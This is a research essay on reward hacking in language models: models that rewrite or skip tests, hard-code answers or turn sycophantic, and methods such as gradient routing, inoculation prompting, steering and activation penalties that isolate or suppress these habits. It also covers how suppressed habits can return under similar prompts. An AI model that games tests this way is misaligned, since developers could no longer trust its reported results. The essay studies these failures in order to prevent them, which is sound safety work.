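OpenAI may not have needed to choose between continuing training and restarting. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, the software developer Willison quotes the company's explanation that it trains these models by taking a pretrained base model and first doing supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people. If OpenAI builds each update this way, a corrected version would start from before the sycophantic training anyway.

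OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger habit that lasted through several models, which began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that the "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

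The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the reward tended to give higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks reusing model outputs as fine-tuning examples helped the habit spread. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

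OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time the company found the cause. For that model, OpenAI describes adding an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, and does not say whether it considered restarting from an earlier checkpoint. A habit of using creature metaphors would hardly justify repeating an expensive training run.

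Restarting GPT-5.5 from its supervised checkpoint would probably not have been enough, because the fine-tuning data already contained examples of the habit. OpenAI would also have had to filter that data and repeat the fine-tuning. Adding the prompt instruction was much easier, but it left the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references back.

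## The case for isolating the habit so that it can be deleted

Restarting discards a policy's honest skills along with its hacks, because both are stored in the same weights. Some researchers therefore design training to keep the two separate. One approach stores the hack in extra parameters, which the developer deletes before release. Another adds something during training that already causes the hack, such as an instruction to cheat, and removes it afterwards.

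### Two sets of added neurons

The first approach comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, a training method in which the developer chooses which parameters each example may update. Ward and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning with language models. Their version, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), has five steps:

1. Freeze the existing model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer, the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*. In Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameters. Their output starts at zero, so the policy behaves as before.
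2. Sample responses with both adapters switched on, and run the detector on them.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged responses. On flagged responses, update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. Switch the forget adapter off, sample responses to other problems on which cheating is impossible, and update only the retain adapter. This is *anchor training*.
5. When training ends, delete the forget adapter.

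A flagged hack keeps its full reward, so the policy gains nothing by evading the detector. The doubling in step 3 serves the same purpose. Without it, flagged hacks would produce about half the total update of other responses, and the detector would act as a mild penalty.

GRAFT also changes the GRPO advantage to A = (r − μ_U)/σ, where μ_U is the average reward of the group's unflagged responses and σ is still the standard deviation of the whole group's rewards. Suppose a group contains six flagged hacks and one honest solution, each earning 1, and one failure earning 0. Ordinary GRPO would give the honest solution an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65. The retain adapter learns only from those two responses, so its updates would be mostly negative. GRAFT's formula gives the honest solution +1.51 and the failure −1.51.

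### Results in Countdown-Code

Ward and colleagues used the same starting policy and detector as in their penalty runs. The detector recognised only always-passing tests. They used LeetCode problems for anchor training. With both adapters on, the trained policy wrote always-passing tests on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter cut hacking of every type to 1.6%, below the 4.7% rate at the start of training.

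The policy kept most of what it had learned about the puzzles. On a version with no editable test, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting policy's, according to the paper's main text. The gain is slightly larger in an appendix, where task performance is 79.2% compared with 60.2%.

Routing accounts for much of the reduction in hacking. When the researchers ignored the detector, updated both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the policy solved as many puzzles as with routing but still hacked on about 22% of attempts. Training on the LeetCode problems alone barely improved puzzle performance, so anchor training does not explain the gain in skill.

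The undetected exploits did not spread even before the deletion, whereas the penalised policy had turned to one of them. Ward and colleagues offer three possible reasons. A policy that already earns full reward from one hack has little to gain from another. The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks more likely, and reinforcing an output that is already likely changes the retain adapter less. Or the forget adapter may absorb most of the update from each undetected hack because it already contains features useful for hacking. They consider their evidence for the last two reasons limited.

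Some of what the forget adapter learned applied to other kinds of cheating. The table shows results on HumanEval and LeetCode problems with editable tests, after training on the arithmetic puzzles. All figures are percentages, and the LeetCode score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Model | HumanEval problems solved | HumanEval always-passing tests | LeetCode score | LeetCode hard-coded answers |
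|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5 | 0.5 | 28.7 | 8.8 |
| GRAFT, before deletion | 67.0 | 6.6 | 27.2 | 30.8 |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 68.9 | 0.2 | 31.3 | 7.6 |
| Inoculation prompting | 61.1 | 4.4 | 26.3 | 23.0 |
| Preventative steering | 36.3 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 34.7 |
| Anchor training only | 75.1 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 7.2 |

The policy often hard-coded answers on LeetCode until Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter. Hard-coding is impossible in the arithmetic puzzles, so this is good evidence that the adapter held more than one memorised trick. Anchor training alone did better than GRAFT on the LeetCode problems, as expected of a policy trained on LeetCode.

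### Stored hacks and a prompt that asks for them

Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT in supervised fine-tuning, using the larger Qwen3-32B and multi-step coding tasks. Half of the training examples contained a hack, and they labelled a random fifth of those. The other hacks stayed in the data, making up about 44% of the unlabelled examples. The researchers then tested each model on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders, sometimes adding a prompt that told the model to look for a way to pass without doing the work.

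*Gradient ascent*, one of the comparison methods, is the closest equivalent of a penalty in this setting. It multiplies the usual update by a negative number, here between −1 and −4, to make the labelled hacks less likely. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, the best gradient-ascent model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. So did every other model except the one trained on all the data and the one trained after removing only the labelled hacks.

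The other prompt separated the models much more clearly.

| Model | Hack rate when asked to hack |
|---|---|
| GRAFT | 0% |
| No further training | About 30% |
| Trained on perfectly filtered data | About 30% |
| GRAFT without routing | About 80% |

On the ordinary prompt, GRAFT without routing hacked as rarely as gradient ascent, but it hacked on about 80% of tasks when asked to hack. A low hacking rate on the ordinary prompt is therefore weak evidence that gradient ascent, or any other method, has removed the habit.

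GRAFT's model attempted only honest solutions under the hacking prompt and found about as many correct ones as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. But each method had only one training run, and each model had only one attempt per task under this prompt, so the true hack rate of GRAFT's model could be a few percent. Ward and colleagues also point out that a model that won't hack when told to is not following instructions, which a developer may not want.

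### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting, which Khalifa and colleagues tried in Countdown-Code, changes only the training prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. They added an instruction to each training prompt, such as a demand for code that works only on the provided test case, and left it out when testing the model. With two of the four instructions, the fine-tuned model solved more problems correctly than the original model, even though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much less well.

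In a separate paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general tendency to speak it.

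Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a rough formula. Let B be how often the untrained model hacks on an ordinary prompt, E how often it hacks when given the instruction, and D how often the training examples hack. After training, with the instruction removed, the predicted rate is

B + k(D − E)

where k is the share of the change that carries over from one prompt to the other. Take B = 5%, D = 100% and k = 1. If the instruction already makes the model hack 80% of the time, the final rate is 25%. An instruction that has no effect leaves E at 5%, and the final rate is 100%. The formula implies that a developer should choose instructions that bring out the hack strongly. In the four settings where Wichers and colleagues could test this, the correlation between eliciting the behaviour and preventing it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. It failed with Qwen-2-7B, which had not been trained to follow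 instructions and ignored them all.

If E is larger than D, the formula gives a final rate below B. Something similar might explain why GRAFT's model hacked less than the untrained one when asked. The forget adapter receives extra-strong updates on hacks, and the retain adapter may learn to counteract the forget adapter. Ward and colleagues did not test this.

The same mechanism can block useful learning. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both empathetic and playful, using prompts that asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, apparently because asking for playful answers also produces empathetic ones.

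Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the policy trains on its own responses. If the instruction makes it cheat nearly every time, there are few honest solutions to reinforce. This probably explains the early fall in true reward that Khalifa and colleagues saw. It also fits Ward and colleagues' finding that inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking and task performance when only half the puzzles allowed cheating, but did worse on both when all of them did.

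According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites work by Wong and colleagues as evidence that the technique only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

A habit tied to a prompt can also return when a user writes something similar. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Inoculation prompting prevented this on ordinary test questions, but prompts worded like the training instruction brought the harmful behaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training responses came from the model itself or included reasoning, which makes the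 training more like reinforcement learning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recover more of the behaviour when they produce internal activations closer to those the training instruction produces.

Replacing the English instruction with an artificial token does not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to an invented "quarantine" token, but related prompts without the token still increased the bad behaviour. These experiments concern general misbehaviour rather than test rewriting, but they suggest that inoculation prompting often suppresses a behaviour without removing it.

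### Steering towards the hack during training

*Preventative steering* supplies the cause inside the network. The developer averages the model's activations over responses that show a trait, subtracts the average over responses that don't, and obtains a vector v. During training, the program replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + εv

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

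In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that express an "evil" persona. A language-model judge scored the trait from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting.

Random vectors and neutral prompts left at least 95% of the trait in place, which is evidence against the idea that the model merely learns to behave badly whenever the extra prompt or vector is present. If that were all it learned, any distinctive cue should work. But the score dropped further when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt at testing, so association with the training context plays some part.

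The two methods seem to work differently. Inoculation prompts lowered the model's average prediction error on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as expected if the prompt leaves the model less to learn. The steering vector raised the error to 3.97. It pushes the activations further towards the trait than fitting the examples requires, so training adjusts the weights in the other direction, and the model leans away from the trait once the vector is removed.

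That difference matters when correction starts after a model has learned a trait. Grant and colleagues took a model that already had the evil persona and continued training it on evil answers. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompting by 0.7. The inoculation test rotated among three prompts. A single fixed prompt worked better, but in a milder case it lowered the score by only 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for steering. Preventative steering can therefore reduce an established trait, although this trait had not been rewarded in reinforcement learning.

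The results for other behaviours are less encouraging. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models to be sycophantic or to invent facts. At the highest steering strength they tried, sycophancy still scored between 28% and 76%, and invention between 70% and 95%. Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. On one benchmark, steering against invention lowered the success rate of such requests from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while steering against sycophancy raised it from 8.2% to 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each result comes from a single run.

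Ward and colleagues built their steering vector from hacking and non-hacking responses. The vector reduced hacking in Countdown-Code but did not eliminate it, and it damaged performance elsewhere, including on HumanEval (36.3%).

### Settled habits, lost skills and unflagged hacks

GRAFT has to be in place before the habit forms. It freezes the original weights, so deleting the forget adapter cannot remove a hack that those weights already produce. The retain adapter might learn to override the hack. In Countdown-Code, hacking did end up below its starting rate, but the starting rate was only 4.7%.

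A dominant hack would also leave the retain adapter with little to learn from. If a group contains only one unflagged response, that response's reward is also the average, so its advantage is zero. Ward and colleagues sampled 16 responses per puzzle. If 90% of responses were hacks and the detector caught them all, about half of the groups would contain fewer than two unflagged responses. In one version of their number-sorting task, the policy learned to hack on every prompt, and GRAFT could not teach it to sort. A penalty did slightly better there because it made sorting more worthwhile.

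Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skill, because honest responses update both adapters. When Ward and colleagues varied the format of the HumanEval and LeetCode prompts, four of five variants showed almost no extra hacking before deletion, and deletion lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. Anchor training is meant to limit this loss. It made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but without it, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy tasks. Developers may struggle to find anchor problems on which they are sure the policy cannot cheat. In the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues instead penalised flagged hacks during anchor training, which brings back some of the pressure to evade the detector.

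Inoculation and steering have a similar drawback because they can also suppress harmless habits that the model should learn. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capitals and checked whether it still learned to use capitals. The rate of capitals was 99.4% after undefended training, 54.8% with inoculation prompting and 50.8% with steering. Stronger settings blocked the evil persona almost completely, but blocked the capitals too.

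Hacks that differ from the flagged ones can also survive deletion. GRAFT often reduced hacking in the toy tasks even when the detector caught only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise. But in an addition task that rewarded filler words, when the words the detector caught were swapped with the ones it missed, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. The detector probably flagged too few hacks after the swap, because it now missed most of the filler words the starting policy used. Inoculation prompting doesn't need a detector, but the developer must know what to ask for, and Wichers and colleagues found that small changes in wording could matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct reduced sycophancy far more than telling it to "respond" that way.

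## What changes inside the network when a rewarded behaviour is penalised

GRAFT gathers a hack into a few added neurons, so a developer knows what to delete. An ordinary penalty can change any weight in the network, and a lower hack rate does not show which weights changed or what happened to the ones that produced the hack. Training may have destroyed those weights, or left them intact but inactive until an unusual prompt activates them again.

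Researchers can use *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network computes its outputs, to investigate what changes when a rewarded behaviour is penalised. They have mostly studied toxic language, artificial counting tasks and models that became broadly harmful, and have done less work on reward hacks.

### Erasure, dormancy and override

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, x, which every layer reads and adds to. Part of what a layer adds comes from its neurons:

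output = Σ_i σ(x · k_i) v_i

Each neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The product x · k_i measures how closely x matches the key. The function σ then turns this product into the neuron's activation, making negative values roughly zero and leaving larger positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron multiplies v_i by its activation and adds the result to x.

Suppose that a single neuron pushes a policy towards rewriting the test. On a hard problem its activation is 2, and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the logit for rewriting, so the neuron adds 3 in total. (These figures are invented.) A penalty could cancel that contribution in three ways:

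- *Erasure*: the value vector shrinks until the neuron adds nothing, however active it is.
- *Dormancy*: both vectors stay the same, but earlier layers change x so that the activation falls from 2 to almost 0.
- *Override*: the neuron still adds 3, and something in a later layer subtracts 3.

The policy behaves identically in each case, so counting hacks cannot tell them apart. The differences only show up inside the network.

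| Hypothesis | Weights behind the hack | Their activity on prompts that used to trigger it | What would bring the hack back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Changed beyond use | None, or unrelated to the hack | Learning it again |
| Dormancy | Almost unchanged | Low | Stimulating the neurons directly |
| Override | Almost unchanged | Still high | Deleting the later component |

A real hack involves many neurons, and a penalty could erase some and silence others. Rewriting a test also draws on abilities a developer wants to keep, such as writing a function that prints a message, so the penalty needs to change whatever leads the policy to use those abilities to cheat. Part of that cause may exist before any hack has earned a reward, since Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite tests from the first training step.

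The training updates give a reason to expect dormancy. The update to a value vector v_i is proportional to the neuron's activation, σ(x · k_i), so v_i stops changing once the neuron is inactive and that activation is close to zero. The update to the key vector also fades when x · k_i is well below zero. Once a penalty has made a neuron inactive, it therefore stops changing the neuron's weights, and only something else, such as later training that activates the neuron for another purpose, would change them further. While a hack is still common, its neurons are active and receive updates, so a late correction might alter them more than an early penalty would.

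### Toxic text in GPT-2

The best-known evidence for dormancy is from a small, old model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, to avoid toxic text. They first looked for the neurons that produced it. They trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's activations, using 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments it had not been trained on.

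The probe's weights form a direction in the same space as the value vectors, so the researchers could search the network for the value vectors closest to that direction, and they collected 128. To see which tokens a vector makes more likely, they multiplied it by the model's representation of every token in its vocabulary. These tokens were mostly swear words and insults. The researchers also subtracted a single toxic vector from the last layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse. The average toxicity score, from an automated rating service, fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

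They then trained the model with DPO. Each training pair contained an ordinary and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. They produced the toxic continuation by steering GPT-2 with the probe. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score settled at 0.208.

The weights hardly changed. Lee and colleagues compared parameters with their original versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Every parameter they compared, including the toxic vectors, had a similarity above 0.99. The activations changed much more. Many value vectors in earlier layers each shifted slightly, and together these shifts moved x away from the region that activates the toxic neurons.

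To reverse the training, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. Multiplying a key by ten cannot turn a negative match into a positive one, so at least some of these neurons were probably still weakly active after the training.

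This rules out complete erasure, because the weights that remained were enough to produce toxic text. It does not show that DPO reduced toxicity by silencing those neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested that claim by running the original models with only the toxic neurons' activations set to their post-training values. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from other parts of the network, or from their combined action. Similarly, a developer who found a few dormant hack neurons in a corrected policy would know one way to reactivate the hack, but not how training had suppressed it.

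High similarity between the weights is also weak evidence that nothing important has changed. In GPT-2, even the weights responsible for the new behaviour had a similarity above 0.99.

Toxic text differs from a reward hack because GPT-2 learned it from pretraining data and no later stage rewarded it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the weight changes were small and widely spread because DPO keeps the model close to a reference policy. This constraint is often negligible in reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a penalty there could change the weights more.

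### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Evidence from small models trained on artificial tasks points more towards override. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) generated the training data from fixed rules so that they would know exactly which abilities a model had before fine-tuning. They trained one model to count how often the letters a, b and c appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b.

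In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly one more time than a. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting a and adding one. If f is the old ability to count a, and g adds one to a number, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). Jain and colleagues call g a *wrapper*, a small change placed over an ability that otherwise stays the same.

The model relied on this trick when b was the target in only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining. It then counted b correctly only in strings that followed the pattern. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model counted a again and its accuracy on b dropped. They could also use a linear probe to read the number of a's from the model's intermediate layers, although the model no longer reported it. An override would produce both results, because the old calculation would continue and something later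 would alter its result.

These results come from fine-tuning at one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At one tenth, the probe recovered the old count less accurately when b had been rare in pretraining. A long or aggressive correction might therefore erase an ability that a gentler one would only hide.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small models to write simple children's stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. At the lower learning rate, none of these methods removed a meaningful amount of information about twists from the intermediate layers. At the higher rate, the models lost some of this information, but not most of it.

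Some of the models also still wrote twists. A classifier found twists in 12% to 69% of the models' stories, depending on the method and learning rate, compared with 12% for a model never trained on twists. Only one of the three methods brought the rate down to that baseline.

Information about twists inside a model that avoids them is also ambiguous evidence, because the model may need to recognise a twist in order not to write one. Similarly, a policy that has properly learned to leave tests alone may still represent that it could edit them, and a probe for this would give a positive result even if the policy had no hidden habit.

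### Persona features in GPT-4o

Larger models also seem to keep the features behind an unwanted behaviour when training reduces it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to study *emergent misalignment*, the broad harmfulness that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the base model, before any fine-tuning into a chat assistant, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then followed four steps:

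1. Measure each feature's average activation on a set of test questions, before and after the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment.
2. Pick out the 1,000 features whose activation rose most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model becomes malicious, and subtract it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether they recover.
4. Interpret the features with the strongest effects by reading the texts that activate them most.

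Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were active on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are evidence that the feature causes misalignment as well as correlating with it.

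Because the autoencoder learned only from the base model, the feature must have existed before the misalignment, and the fine-tuned model used it more. Fine-tuning probably strengthened the feature because doing so could reduce training error. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original model and changed nothing else, the model became better at predicting every dataset of incorrect advice they tried.

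### Retraining on good examples

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the process in a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They continued training it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. The paper gives the number of examples as both 120 and 200, although 35 steps of four make 140. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

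The features behind the misalignment also became less active. After the health training, though, the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original task reverse the harmful training more effectively, while good examples from other tasks mainly stop its effects from spreading.

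These measurements show that activation fell, but the researchers did not test whether any feature was erased. Even if every feature had returned exactly to its original level, the toxic persona feature would still have been part of the network, as it was before the misalignment, so erasing it would take more than undoing the fine-tuning. The feature also activates strongly on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play an unrestricted character, so a clever enough user might still activate it.

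A feature with raised activity may still matter in a model that behaves well. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, though the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only in models trained on larger shares of bad data. A developer who checked only the model's answers after the health training could miss a similar internal difference.

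Behavioural tests suggest the same thing. Dubiński and colleagues also made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then retrained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, far more than Wang and colleagues used. On the usual test questions, it then gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. When they added a system prompt about coding, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight questions, though rarely. Dormancy would explain this well, since prompts resembling the original training could still trigger the old behaviour. But the researchers did not examine the network's activations, so they cannot rule out an override that works less well on coding prompts.

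Retraining may also work by strengthening features that compete with the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found several features that had become less active in misaligned models and could realign a model when the researchers turned them up again. Turning down many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Harmful fine-tuning raised features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak characters, and lowered those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. If a penalty on hacking also strengthened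 such competing features, the model could stop hacking while the features behind the hack stayed active.

The speed of realignment may be partly an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this depended on superficial properties of the training data. After the researchers evened out these properties while preserving the data's meaning, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. Its internal representations drifted back and forth throughout, regardless of the direction in which its behaviour was changing. The overall distance between a corrected model and its earlier version is therefore a poor measure of what it has unlearned.

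Wang and colleagues also briefly studied reward hacking by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that altered tests, skipped them or hard-coded the results. The model scored zero for misalignment on the main test questions. However, its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest answers, and less active than in the models trained on bad advice. They tried realigning the insecure-code model but not this one, so it is unclear whether training on good examples would reduce the feature activity that reward hacking had increased.

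### The shortcut direction in test-rewriting models

Wu and Tang measured activations throughout the training of their two test-rewriting models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They looked for three concepts they called "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness". For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that were unrelated to programming and differed only in the concept. In one shortcut pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closed tickets, and the second describes fixing the underlying problem.

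They used 60 of the pairs to calculate a direction d for each concept, by the same kind of subtraction that produces a steering vector. They took the activations from the last token of each sentence, in layers 60–75% of the way through the network. The three directions sorted the remaining 20 pairs perfectly. A response's score for a concept is h · d, where h is the response's activations, so the score is higher when those activations lie further along d.

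Wu and Tang extracted the three directions once from the original model, once from a model trained without access to the tests and once from a model that had learned to rewrite them. In both trained models, each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its counterpart in the original. But the shortcut score rose with the hack rate in the models that could rewrite tests and stayed level in those that could not. Hacks had a higher shortcut score than responses without a hack in about 97% of comparisons. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51–57%. Deception scores rose only modestly, and evaluation-awareness scores rose in Phi-4-mini but hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B.

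These results suggest that hacking makes more use of a concept the model already had, much as misaligned GPT-4o made more use of an existing persona. If so, a penalty could reduce hacking just by making the concept less active, without removing it.

The cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they appear. They show that the models still represented a fixed set of sentences the same way. A model could do that and still have developed new connections that lead it to rewrite the test when a programming problem is hard. The comparison also includes no penalised model, so it cannot show what a penalty does to the directions or the scores.

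### A penalty based on activations

Wu and Tang did use the shortcut direction to build a penalty. They convert each response's shortcut score into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average of its group, with a floor on the standard deviation for groups whose scores are nearly equal. The more successful version of the method changes the reward r to

r′ = r · (1 − α · sigmoid(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

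where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and α sets the strength. In the main experiments α is 2. A rewritten test that earns 3.5 points and scores one standard deviation above average then receives about −1.6. Even a response barely above average loses its whole reward. The paper describes taking the activations at the last token of the prompt, but there every response in a group would have the same score, so the measurement presumably comes from the responses themselves.

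Models trained with this penalty hacked much less than models given the same training without it, and a smaller test on newer models had similar results. Qwen3-4B's hack rate was 18.1% with the penalty and 79.0% without it, and Qwen3-8B's was 16.0% with it and 75.2% without. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems honestly with the penalty, 1.2% without it, and 15.2% when it could not rewrite tests during training.

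Wu and Tang penalise only above-average shortcut scores so that the policy gains nothing by pushing its score as low as possible. That protection would fail in a policy that hacks almost every time. If all the responses in a group are hacks, those with above-average scores lose their reward and the others keep 3.5 points. Training then reinforces the hacks that resemble shortcuts least, which could teach the policy to hack with lower scores. A penalty that treated every hack alike would provide no signal in such a group. Wu and Tang applied their penalty from the start of training and did not try it on a policy that already hacked.

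Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much hacking depends on this one direction. They removed the positive part of the shortcut direction from the activations while the models generated responses. Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 53.4%, far more than with the penalty. Either the models could hack by another internal route, or blocking the direction in some layers left enough of it in others for hacking to continue.

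Better-chosen directions may have more effect. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models during long tasks with software tools, adjusting the steering strength as the model worked. This significantly reduced reward hacking with little loss of ability, and directions found in coding tasks also reduced it in other domains. The result strengthens the case that some shared internal features contribute to different hacks. But steering changes activations while a model runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so it is closer to a developer's manual override than to unlearning.

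### Comparing a policy before, during and after hacking

A literature search found no study that examined the same model's internals before it learned a reward hack, while it was hacking and after a penalty had corrected it, although the search was limited and may have missed recent work. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does use a fixed sparse autoencoder to track changes during reinforcement learning. The closest three-stage comparison is Wang and colleagues' work on insecure code, but it used example answers instead of rewards for both the harmful training and the correction.

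In a suitable experiment, researchers would save the policy at all three stages and train a control for the same length of time with the loophole closed. They would first find the neurons or features that cause hacking in the hacking policy by changing their activations and measuring the hack rate. They could then check whether the same components were still active on hard problems in the corrected policy, and copy in their activations from the hacking policy. If the hack returned, the penalty probably had not erased it. If the components were still active without causing a hack, researchers could look for a component later in the network that cancels their effect.

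The control is essential because steering can produce a behaviour in a model that never had the habit. For example, ordinary GPT-4o became malicious when Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction. Steering a corrected policy into rewriting tests would therefore reveal a leftover habit only if the same steering had less effect on the control.

Wu and Tang already have most of the models for a smaller version of this comparison, since they trained policies without a loophole, with a loophole, and with both a loophole and a penalty. They could measure the three directions in the penalised policies using the same sentences and prompts. But those policies received the penalty from the first step, so the results would be about a habit that never fully formed. Testing late correction would require starting from the version of Phi-4-mini that hacks almost every time.

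## Whether the habit comes back

The hack rate can be low after a correction whether the penalty removed the habit or only suppressed it. A developer can learn more by rewarding the hack again and measuring how quickly it returns.

### The relearning-speed test

The test compares the corrected policy with a control that started from the same checkpoint and trained for just as long with the loophole closed, so it never earned a reward for hacking. The experimenter then rewards the hack in both, with the same problems and training settings. If T_corrected and T_control are the numbers of steps they take to reach a chosen hack rate, such as 25%, the savings ratio is

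S = T_control / T_corrected

If the correction removed the habit, S should be close to 1. A ratio well above 1 suggests that something from the earlier hacking survived. Psychologists call faster relearning "savings", and *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models that had switched languages. The researchers retrained the models on the old language, measured accuracy every 100 steps and interpolated to find when it crossed a threshold. They also swapped groups of layers between models to find where the advantage came from. The same method could be used on a corrected policy.

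Differences in starting hack rate can distort S. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, a hack that earns 1 and an honest attempt that fails and earns 0. Under the policy-gradient update described earlier, the hack's probability p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², so a policy that starts at 0.1% needs almost ten times as many expected updates to reach 25% as one that starts at 1%. A corrected policy that hacks slightly more often than the control will relearn sooner even if nothing else remains of the habit. If the penalty has pushed its rate below the control's, it may relearn slowly even though the weights behind the hack are intact. GRPO's rescaling changes the size of this effect, but a lower starting rate still slows the hack's return.

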